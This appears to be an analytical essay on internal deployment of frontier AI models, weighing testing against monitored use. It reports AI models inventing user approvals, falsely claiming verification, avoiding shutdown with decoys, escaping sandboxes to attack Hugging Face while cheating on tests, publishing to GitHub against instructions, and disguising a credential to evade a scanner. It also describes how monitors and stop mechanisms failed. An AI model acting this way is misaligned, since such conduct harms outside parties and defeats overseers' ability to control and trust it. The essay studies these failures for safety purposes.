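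By the same reasoning, a test with no failures proves little. If 1,000 sessions pass without a failure, the testers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about three in 1,000. At that rate, a company whose agents run 40,000 sessions a day could have more than 100 failures a day.

Testers can automate most of the sessions, as Anthropic does. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts over the whole assessment of Mythos Preview, which took much longer than the first day. A hundred thousand realistic sessions would almost certainly include a one-in-10,000 failure but have only about a 10% chance of including a one-in-a-million failure.

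The table counts completions, and a long agentic session may contain hundreds of them. A team could run 100 sessions of 300 completions each in a day, which would supply the 30,000 in the top row. Anthropic does not say how many sessions its check included, but for the more common failures, the number of sessions was probably a smaller problem than the kind.

The formula also assumes that failures are as frequent in the test as in use. Testers can make failures more likely by creating the conditions that lead to them. Monitoring showed that Mythos Preview was most likely to get round a restriction when it lacked the access it needed for its task, or when an outage or bug stopped it from finishing. A tester who knows this can withhold access or break a tool. If the model misbehaves in one session out of 100 under those conditions, about 300 sessions will be enough. The learning-first side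 can reply that Anthropic knew which conditions to create because its staff had already used the model.

### When a model recognises a test

Failures may also be rarer in tests because the model can tell that it is being tested. Running more tests will not expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion in Mythos Preview by examining the model's internal activity as well as its words. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, it found signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thought this rate was low enough that the tests, together with its other evidence, gave it a reasonably complete picture of how the model behaves in unusual situations.

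Models can recognise tests more often than that when asked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of its own sessions and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the sessions from each group of standard tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

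A model that can recognise a test may not think about it while working, and it may notice a test without writing anything about it. Testers therefore need to measure both how well a model recognises tests and how often it mentions them in its reasoning. In the tests of misalignment, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use.

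Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June 2026, considered the possibility of a test somewhat more often than many earlier Claude models. Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to reduce this awareness and saw no dramatic change in behaviour. The company concluded that the awareness was unlikely to be hiding extreme misbehaviour in the kinds of situation it had tested.

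Zvi Mowshowitz is less reassured, arguing in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 assessment, that a model's awareness of tests would undermine them much more if the model really were dangerously misaligned. This is a strong objection, because a well-meaning model has no reason to behave differently when it recognises a test, so experiments on it reveal little about how a hostile model would use the same knowledge. Anthropic's experiment still helps address the more ordinary worry that a model is careful when tested and sloppy at work.

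A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic suggested in its preliminary investigation that the models may have interpreted signs of a real connection in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. They were also willing to take harmful actions to solve the exercise.

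An evaluation can itself do damage, so it needs monitoring too. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic did not notice 141,006 cases of unintended internet access, including the three incidents, until it went back over its records. Anthropic had reviewed some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it had looked only at a sample of transcripts afterwards. A reviewer who reads one transcript in 100 has about a 3% chance of seeing at least one of three particular transcripts. In the system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in security evaluations.

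### Replaying real work with an unreleased model

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes that model's last response and has the unreleased model write a new one. Other models then grade the responses for known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new kinds. After release, OpenAI repeats the measurements on real conversations to check its predictions.

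The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, from which identifying details had been automatically removed. For GPT-5.4, researchers recorded predictions of how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur, such as lying about tool use, before looking at the real rates. They also worked out what the method would have predicted for earlier versions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues report that, where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7 of the 13 (54%). With so few cases, the replay method's true accuracy could plausibly be as low as about 64%. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour, including those that the usual tests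 did not cover, the replays were right about 84% of changes of that size.

The predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. GPT-5 models sometimes used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, a behavior OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 responses, but it did so 35.2 times, 21 times as often as predicted.

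Overall, the replays predicted GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The replays were more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where a rate changed substantially. A company most needs to know about these changes, but it cannot tell beforehand which rates will change that much.

The method made tests look real to GPT-5.2, which labelled 5.1% of replays as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of genuine conversations. Replays can also reveal unfamiliar faults. OpenAI found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have uncovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the version in which it first appeared. This is only modest evidence that the method would catch the next new behaviour, because it concerns a single, fairly common one that was identified in hindsight.

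Agentic work is harder to replay. An agent may use its tools hundreds of times in a session, and each result affects what it does next. If testers run an unreleased model on the live systems, it could do the damage they are trying to predict. If they disconnect it from those systems, the session soon stops resembling the original.

OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools. Researchers took about 120,000 coding sessions in which employees had used GPT-5.4 and replayed the last part of each with GPT-5.5. They gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one in 49.5% of comparisons, about what guessing would produce, up from 11.6% when the imitating model didn't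 have the extra material.

In these replays, GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. A company could therefore get a useful warning about an agent before any employee used it. However, the original record is less helpful when the new model takes a very different approach from the old one. Replaying old work also does little to test how a more capable model will handle the new jobs that staff give it. Anthropic's 24-hour check included a week of real coding prompts, but the worst behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only later.

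OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use tests designed to provoke rare, severe failures. Replays also need logs from an earlier model, so a precaution-first company can make them a condition of deployment only if it or someone else has already put an earlier model into use.

### What changed with later models

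After Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that the 24-hour check had been worthwhile and that it would run one for future models too. Its June system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two versions of the same underlying model, has no separate section on such a check. Anthropic may still have run one, but the card's structure doesn't show whether it lasted longer or led to a different decision.

The card does report that when staff used early snapshots of the model, Anthropic again found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 completions, about as often as with Mythos Preview. In one case the model invented a message from a user approving a change to an experiment, and then made the change. In another it falsely claimed to have verified that a software package was genuine.

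In the oddest case, several copies of the model were working on mathematics problems, and some had accidentally been started in the same workspace, where they competed for the same resources. They began shutting one another down, and some disguised their work or set up decoys to avoid being shut down. A tester would have been unlikely to write this scenario, since it began with a mistake in setting up the agents.

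Otherwise, use of Mythos 5 produced fewer surprises than before. Anthropic concluded that nothing in the feedback from staff and outside pilot users seriously contradicted its test results. It had improved its tests after Mythos Preview, for instance by using more realistic settings, but Mythos 5 was only slightly more capable than its predecessor. Better tests and a smaller gain in capability would both reduce surprises, so the agreement between the tests and the feedback does not prove that the new tests would work for another large jump in capability.

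### Longer tests or monitored use

Critics of the 24-hour check can reasonably argue that it was too short to show what testing can do. The team had not rehearsed it, and the testers had little time for long sessions. Training had already produced a version of the behaviour that later caused problems. A later test found the escape from the sealed-off computer, and OpenAI has since shown that researchers can simulate agentic work convincingly. With two or three weeks and a few deliberately broken tools, Anthropic might well have discovered the model's tendency to get round restrictions, one of the most common failures.

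On the other reading, no test of reasonable length could have replaced use. The risk came largely from how freely staff used Mythos Preview. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the long-running model it temporarily withdrew from staff. Anthropic also relies on use to decide how far to trust its tests. One of its main reasons for thinking that Mythos 5's awareness of tests had not misled the company was that pilot users had seen little new or frequent misbehaviour. Mowshowitz, who doubts much of Anthropic's reasoning, also thinks internal pilot use is valuable if properly monitored.

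The evidence supports the first reading for failures that are fairly common or have a known trigger, and the second for failures that are very rare or arise from new kinds of work. But a company can limit who uses the model and what it can access during monitored use. For example, it could let 200 employees from different departments use the model for two weeks on copies of their files, with no access to live systems. This pilot would include much of the variety that Anthropic's small group lacked, but it would miss some failures that depend on real access. At 20 sessions per person each working day, it would produce 40,000 sessions, which is enough for one-in-10,000 failures but far too few for one-in-a-million ones.

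Robert Trager's point that iterative deployment works best when each model differs little from the last one also applies to tests. In its risk update, Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the steps between previous releases.

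## When a first failure costs too much to learn from

Practical testing can't find every failure, so a company has to expect some after it deploys a new model internally. Supporters of learning-first accept this because they expect the early failures to be small and reversible. Whether they are right depends on what the model damages and who can repair the damage.

### From a deleted job to a sabotaged successor

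One of OpenAI's models almost caused a minor harm. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the model found many stuck processes on the machine it was using and issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did nothing. If it had worked, staff might have lost some unsaved work and spent an afternoon restarting their jobs.

Leaks are harder to repair, and how much harder depends on what gets out. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model published a researcher's access token, a digital key, in a public collection of code. A company can cancel a token in minutes, and after that it hardly matters who copied it. But *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also leaked private images from ChatGPT users. OpenAI can ask a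 website to take an image down, but it can't delete copies that people have already made.

If an agent attacks another company, the developer can do little to repair the damage except share its logs and pay compensation. The victim has to work out what the agent touched, rebuild the affected machines and replace its passwords.

Nobody can get stolen weights back, and whoever has them can pass on more copies. The theft matters less to the developer's business once newer models overtake the stolen one, but a stolen model that can break into computers will keep that ability.

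The harm from a sabotaged successor could be trivial or disastrous, depending on whether someone finds the sabotage in time. Suppose a model helps write the training code for the next one and plants a flaw that makes the new model overlook certain kinds of rule-breaking. If an engineer finds the flaw the next morning, the company goes back to an earlier snapshot and loses a day. If nobody finds it, the company may use the flawed model to monitor other models and to help build the one after that.

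A harm that would take an hour to undo can become permanent if nobody notices it. Companies can make many harms easier to reverse, for example by keeping backups, using passwords that expire quickly and reviewing logs every day. These measures help much less when model weights are stolen or other people's private data is exposed.

### Keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974 show how the possibility of learning more should affect when to take an irreversible step. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered the development of wild land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

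Suppose, with invented figures, that a town can flood a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir is worth $12 million if the town builds it now and $10 million if it builds next year, because waiting loses a year of water. Leaving the valley alone for good is worth either nothing or $18 million, with equal chances, and a survey due in a year will show which.

The town does better on average if it waits for the survey. Half the time it will build and get $10 million, and half the time it will keep the valley and get $18 million, which averages $14 million. That is $2 million more than it would average by building now, even though it loses a year of water by waiting. A town that looked only at averages would build now, because the untouched valley is worth $9 million on average.

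Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the amount that new information adds to the value of waiting. A town that waited without a survey would build next year and get $10 million. With the survey it can expect $14 million, so the quasi-option value is $4 million, which is more than the $2 million cost of the delay. Quasi-option value exists even for a town that does not mind taking risks. Henry concluded that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

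This gives precaution-first some support, but the town receives the survey whether or not it builds, whereas much of what a company learns about a new model comes from using it. If use were the only source of information, a company that waited would know no more at the end than at the start, and would have delayed without gaining any quasi-option value.

In practice, a company does get some information while it waits. Testers finish longer evaluations, security staff attack the isolated environment to look for gaps, and other companies report accidents. The company can also take a smaller, reversible step, such as letting staff use the model on copies of their files. Under the theory, this limited use is better than either full access or simple delay, provided it teaches the company most of what full access would.

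### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the size of the failure. Suppose that early use consists of n sessions, and each has a probability p of a failure that costs L. The expected loss is n·p·L. Controls that the company writes in advance would stop a share k of the failures, so they would save k·n·p·L. Waiting for those controls takes T days and costs c a day. If the company will learn the same things later either way, then waiting pays when

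c·T < k·n·p·L

The figures that follow are illustrative. If a company runs 100,000 sessions, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure, it should expect one failure. Controls that stop 30% of failures would reduce that to 0.7, so waiting for them averts 0.3 failures on average. That is worth $30,000 if a failure costs $100,000, and $3 billion if it costs $10 billion. The table shows how long a delay would be worthwhile if each day cost the company $1 million.

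| Cost of one failure | Expected saving from the controls | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $30,000 | about 43 minutes |
| $10 million | $3 million | 3 days |
| $100 million | $30 million | 30 days |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | 3,000 days, or more than eight years |

A company that makes its engineers wait two weeks to avoid a few deleted jobs is wasting money, even if its controls are perfect. If a failure would cause a $10 billion loss, the same wait would be justified even if the controls stopped only one failure in 700.

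Nobody knows k, the share of failures the controls would stop, in advance. OpenAI's limit on the length of GPT-3's answers looked sensible but turned out to have little effect on misuse. Uncertainty about k matters most for medium-sized harms. If a failure costs $50 million, a two-week delay is worth it if the controls stop at least 28% of failures, and people at the company could reasonably disagree for months about whether they would.

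The eight-year delay in the bottom row is absurd because k depends on T. Engineers build the most useful controls first, so after some weeks another day of work adds very little. A company should keep waiting only while the next day's improvement is worth more than the day costs. In the $10 billion case, it should wait until another day would raise the share of failures stopped by less than 0.01 percentage points.

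A very expensive failure is also likely to be much rarer than a cheap one. If the $10 billion failure happens once in 10 million sessions, the saving falls to $30 million and the longest worthwhile delay to 30 days. A company can hardly tell the two rates apart by testing. If 100,000 test sessions pass without a failure, the testers can be confident only that the rate is below about three in 100,000, which is consistent with both. For the worst harms, the company has no useful count of how often the model causes them, so the decision rests mostly on judgement about what the model could do.

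The learning-first side has a good objection to the assumption that learning is the same whether or not the company waits. During the delay, the company may be training a more capable model. If a weakness first appears in that model because of the delay, the failure could be larger than it would have been in the old one. Waiting is then worthwhile only if c·T + D is less than k·n·p·L, where D is the value of the postponed lessons. A company can reduce D by allowing limited use in the meantime.

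An equally good objection to learning-first is that some losses leave nobody able to learn from them. Suppose each new model carries a 1% chance of a disaster from which the company, or everyone else, can't recover. Over 20 models, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 18%. A business that loses a little money on some products and makes more on others can rely on averages because it survives to collect the gains. It can't rely on them when a single failure would rule out any later gains.

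The answer also depends on who does the calculation. L should include everyone's losses, but a company may count only its own. If it expects to pay for a tenth of the damage, it will be willing to wait only a tenth as long as it should.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring its agents' ability to hack, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents did serious damage to the company, which had no part in the testing.

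In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The tests ran in isolated environments that were supposed to keep the agents off the open internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later, describes what the agents did after they got out. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Meanwhile, they gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. OpenAI's products kept working, and OpenAI found no effect from these events on its customers' data.

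A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also prepared for customers, took part as well. The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 exercises. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the correct answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them.

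Much of the damage was reversible, because Hugging Face could rebuild its servers and change its credentials, but nobody could make the private data that the agents had exposed private again. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's first relevant alert came on 19 July, and it connected its own agents to the attack the next day.

METR (2026) and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently and counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these took part in the attack. The waiting calculation treats each session as a separate risk, but here one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others, which made a single failure much more damaging. A company that counted only sessions would have underestimated L.

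The July attack also followed earlier failures. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. Security staff closed the gaps they knew about, and the evaluations resumed within days. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI now accepts that it should have acted earlier on some of these signals.

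This counts against the argument that early failures teach lessons while doing little harm. The less harmful failures did come first, but the people who decided whether to restart the tests had not learned from them. On the other hand, OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot", and it did come before Astra, which is even better at hacking, reached customers. A company that had not found this weakness in July might have found it later, in Astra.

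OpenAI had suitable controls before the attack but had not applied them to these tests. It had checked the isolated environment beforehand, but it did not monitor these evaluations as it did many of its large training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. Afterwards it repeated the hacking exercises with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. In the waiting calculation, k could therefore exceed 0.99 for safeguards that OpenAI had already built.

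Those safeguards might also have hidden some of the hacking ability that OpenAI wanted to measure, but a monitor could have avoided this. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it improved its monitors. A monitor from June might have alerted the team later, or not at all.

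OpenAI then searched its records and found dozens of other incidents. In June, an agent had got round restrictions on a website for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI has no evidence that the agent read individual patients' records, but the Australian authorities were not told until September, according to TechSpot. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by 23 October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. An outside victim can't begin repairs until it knows about the damage, so late discovery makes even a reversible harm worse.

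### Two pauses in training

After finding the attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution under tighter restrictions, then reviewed each kind of work before letting that work restart. In late July it also began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

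OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every agentic use of the model.

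Astra had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI was acting on what the model might be able to do. By 1 September it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model met the Critical threshold because it had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is close to the example of the town waiting for its survey, because OpenAI restricted Astra while it was uncertain whether the model met the threshold, and found out through specialists' tests, without general use by staff.

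OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer than the others, first using smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and the new safeguards. By the time it restarted the large run on 28 August, it had strengthened the isolation between its systems, reduced each service's access and widened monitoring. It had also turned the hardest hacking exercises into a test with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

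On 20 September, another research model got out of its environment. It was working on an information-search task and should have had no internet access, but it sent questions to a public chatbot. The known harm was slight compared with July, and the failure of the automatic shutdown was more worrying than the harm. TechSpot reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

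OpenAI had therefore fixed one of July's main problems, because a monitor was now watching and worked quickly. But its new network restrictions still had a gap, and its emergency stop failed when needed. A company that had put both controls on a checklist in August could have truthfully ticked them off and still had the September escape. To estimate k properly, it would have had to stage an escape and see whether the run stopped.

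OpenAI paused training again. This time it also stopped evaluations and suspended use of its most capable models with tools. Instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped, it planned a new run with better alignment training. Kahn concludes that the August improvements had been insufficient, which is hard to dispute.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the agents found weaknesses in almost all of the few services that still had outside connections. OpenAI fixed these before any other model could use them. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose maintainers then released corrected versions. OpenAI learned about its failures without anyone being harmed, and the exercise took some computing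 and a short delay.

Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. Internal use of the most advanced models also resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI now trains these models offline and plans to continue until it thinks its safeguards are good enough to connect them to the internet.

In November OpenAI described a faster way to stop models in development. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and that research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be about 250 times as fast as in September, if the mechanism works when it is needed.

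### What the controls cost

The clearest figure is for monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If the monitored agents need 1,000 processors, their monitors need about 200 more. The figure varies a lot between kinds of work, and it is relative to the monitored inference, not to OpenAI's total computing.

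That money pays for a detector that examines the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated reviewers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff should pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An agent could still do a lot of harm in an hour, especially if it shares what it finds with others.

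Unlike rebuilding an isolated environment, monitoring has a running cost and need not delay anything. The waiting calculation still works if the price of the monitors replaces c·T. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an evaluation costs $5 million to run, so that monitoring it costs $1 million. If there is a 1 in 20 chance of an attack, and the monitors have a 50% chance of preventing it, they are worth buying when an attack would cost more than $40 million. OpenAI also has to pay for monitoring on all the evaluations where nothing happens, so it would be unfair to judge the price only by the one that went wrong.

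The pauses and rebuilding were probably much more expensive, though OpenAI has not put a price on them. It refers to "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many tasks involving Astra were still on hold in mid-August while engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety work.

Some of that bill was for security that Astra would have needed anyway. But OpenAI could have extended its existing monitors to the July evaluations using about a fifth as much computing as the evaluations used for inference. Because it did not, it had to pay for the monitors later, and both it and Hugging Face had to pay for an emergency.

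### Where controls have to start

The July and September failures both arose in training and evaluation, before internal deployment in the usual sense. CyberScoop reports that a few OpenAI staff had already been using the main July model for research, but the attack came from the tests, not their work. A gate that kept the model from the rest of the company would therefore not have prevented the attack.

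Precaution-first, as people usually describe it, requires tests before use but doesn't address the risk of the tests themselves, which may be the most dangerous thing a company does with a model. Testers push the model towards harmful behaviour, sometimes with its safeguards off, and a model still in training may not yet have learned to behave safely. A cautious company that wanted solid evidence about hacking before it gave a model to staff could have run the same evaluation OpenAI ran.

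The isolation, the monitors and a tested stop mechanism therefore have to be ready before a model first uses tools, whether in training or evaluation. Controls that depend on knowing how staff will use the model, such as detailed rules for each department, can come later. A company could, without contradiction, put precautions first in its training environment and learn from experience which office tasks need a person's approval.

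Capability thresholds are not enough to decide when the early controls should begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High, but the model still took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI has since moved its requirements earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a company should have structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, such as the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for an AI model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment,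 starting with isolating models during research.

The early controls also have to cover outside testers, so a developer that sends its model to a contractor has to check the contractor's clusters as well as secure its own. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office in the US Congress, describes a similar case at Meta, where a model still in development hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up its environment wrongly and left the model with internet access. Anthropic's models had also reached real systems through an outside company's test environment.

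Monitors also have to run throughout training, with someone ready to stop it, because the model keeps changing. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main July model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication between agents both became more frequent as the run went on. Training had rewarded some of the cheating. Testers who examined the model on the first day would have seen better behaviour than that of the model that later attacked Hugging Face.

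## Whether lessons from use become controls

A company can have isolation, monitoring and an off switch ready before a model first uses tools, but it still has to learn many details from use. The learning-first argument assumes that the company will turn those lessons into effective controls. In the best documented case, OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff in 2026 and later restored access with new safeguards.

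### The long-running model

OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. In May the company announced that it had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI allowed limited internal use and monitored what the model did.

Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a method that needed noticeably fewer. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Its isolated environment should have prevented the upload, but after an hour it found a way out and published the result.

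In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt after detecting a credential, so the model disguised the credential. It explained what it was doing in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning. OpenAI concluded that approving or blocking one action at a time was no longer enough. In a session that lasts for days, each step may look acceptable even if together they lead to something nobody would approve.

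After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use and built new evaluations from what had gone wrong. For the contest, for example, an engineer could set up a fake copy of the public site, give the model the same two conflicting instructions and count how often it tries to publish. OpenAI reports that when it improved results on its incident-based evaluations, behaviour in real use also became safer.

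OpenAI also found that some of the trouble arose because its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer. After it trained the model to remember them, the model behaved as intended for longer. This partly answers Mowshowitz's complaint about patching symptoms, because a model that remembers "post only on Slack" doesn't need a separate patch for every public website. Better memory would not have prevented the disguised credential, however, since the model was deliberately evading the scanner.

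OpenAI then built a monitor that reviews the whole session as it develops. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Users could also see more clearly what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second coding agent with normal safety checks switched off, although it did not need to. In another, after a computing resource disappeared, the model began logging in to the same user's other machines. It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines.

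OpenAI restored limited access after the replay. When it published its account on 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious evasion of the new safeguards.

### What made the pause possible

The model was still in limited use, so OpenAI could withdraw it without stopping work across the company. Anthropic would have found this harder with Claude Mythos Preview, which it opened to widespread internal use after the 24-hour check. By the time anyone understood that model's rarer failures, pausing it would have interrupted work in many departments.

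OpenAI says it could find the problems and stop because of the limits and the monitoring. Both were precautions taken before staff began using the model. The case therefore supports starting small and watching closely, but not opening a new model to everyone and waiting for complaints.

It also helped that the failures were easy to see. One was a post on a public website, and in another the model described what it was doing. If a model had hidden its actions, there might have been no incident to learn from.

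The pause came too late to recall what the model had published. OpenAI quickly closed the submission on GitHub, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method. Six successive record-breaking entries cited it, as the record fell from 3,030 steps to 2,890. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which the research company Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. Claude had read the OpenAI model's submission and built on its method.

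The leak hurt nobody and gave the contest a useful idea. But if the file had contained customers' private messages or an unreleased method worth millions of dollars, closing the submission would have done just as little to undo the leak. OpenAI learned from the leak how persistent the model was, and it was partly luck that the leak was harmless.

### How much the replay proved

OpenAI has not published the number of situations it replayed or the share of unwanted actions that the monitor caught. The number matters because a small test can't rule out a substantial miss rate. If the replay included 20 serious violations and the monitor caught them all, its true miss rate for such violations could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. If it caught all of 300, the upper limit would be about 1%.

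Randomness makes a small replay even harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour, partly because engineers could not perfectly recreate the original situations. If a replayed session goes well, the model may just have happened to act differently that time.

The choice of situations also favoured the new safeguards, because OpenAI had designed them in response to the same kinds of incident. Good results in the replay therefore don't show whether the safeguards would work in new situations. OpenAI could have withheld half of the incidents from the people building the monitor and replayed only those. It may have done this, but it does not mention it in its account.

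The weeks of use after the replay are better evidence, since they included situations that nobody had chosen. But OpenAI relied partly on the new monitor to detect anything serious. An evasion that the monitor missed would appear in the record as a normal session, unless the user noticed it.

OpenAI ran the replay and rated the severity of the missed actions itself, and it reports no outside check of either. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are generally too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. "Considerably more" is an example. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, also warns that training may only teach models to do well on companies' alignment tests. Evaluations built from incidents carry the same risk once the company trains against them. OpenAI's report of safer behaviour in real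 use partly addresses this concern, but it published no figures showing how large the improvement was.

In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps as of 21 July, the day after OpenAI published its account. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. An arrangement like this could have provided the check that the July replay lacked.

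### What the case says about iterative deployment

OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. The case supports several steps of the learning-first argument. Existing tests had missed the behaviour, but the company noticed it early and within weeks used what it learned to create new tests, training and monitoring. It also withdrew a model that its staff valued.

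But the contest incident, the most striking of those OpenAI describes, happened in an evaluation, and the disguised credential came from a problem with a scoring system. A precaution-first company could have given the model the same two tasks before any employee used it for everyday work. It would still have needed to contain the model during testing, which OpenAI's isolated environment failed to do. The older tests failed because they were too short for a model that could keep going for hours, which supports longer tests as much as earlier use.

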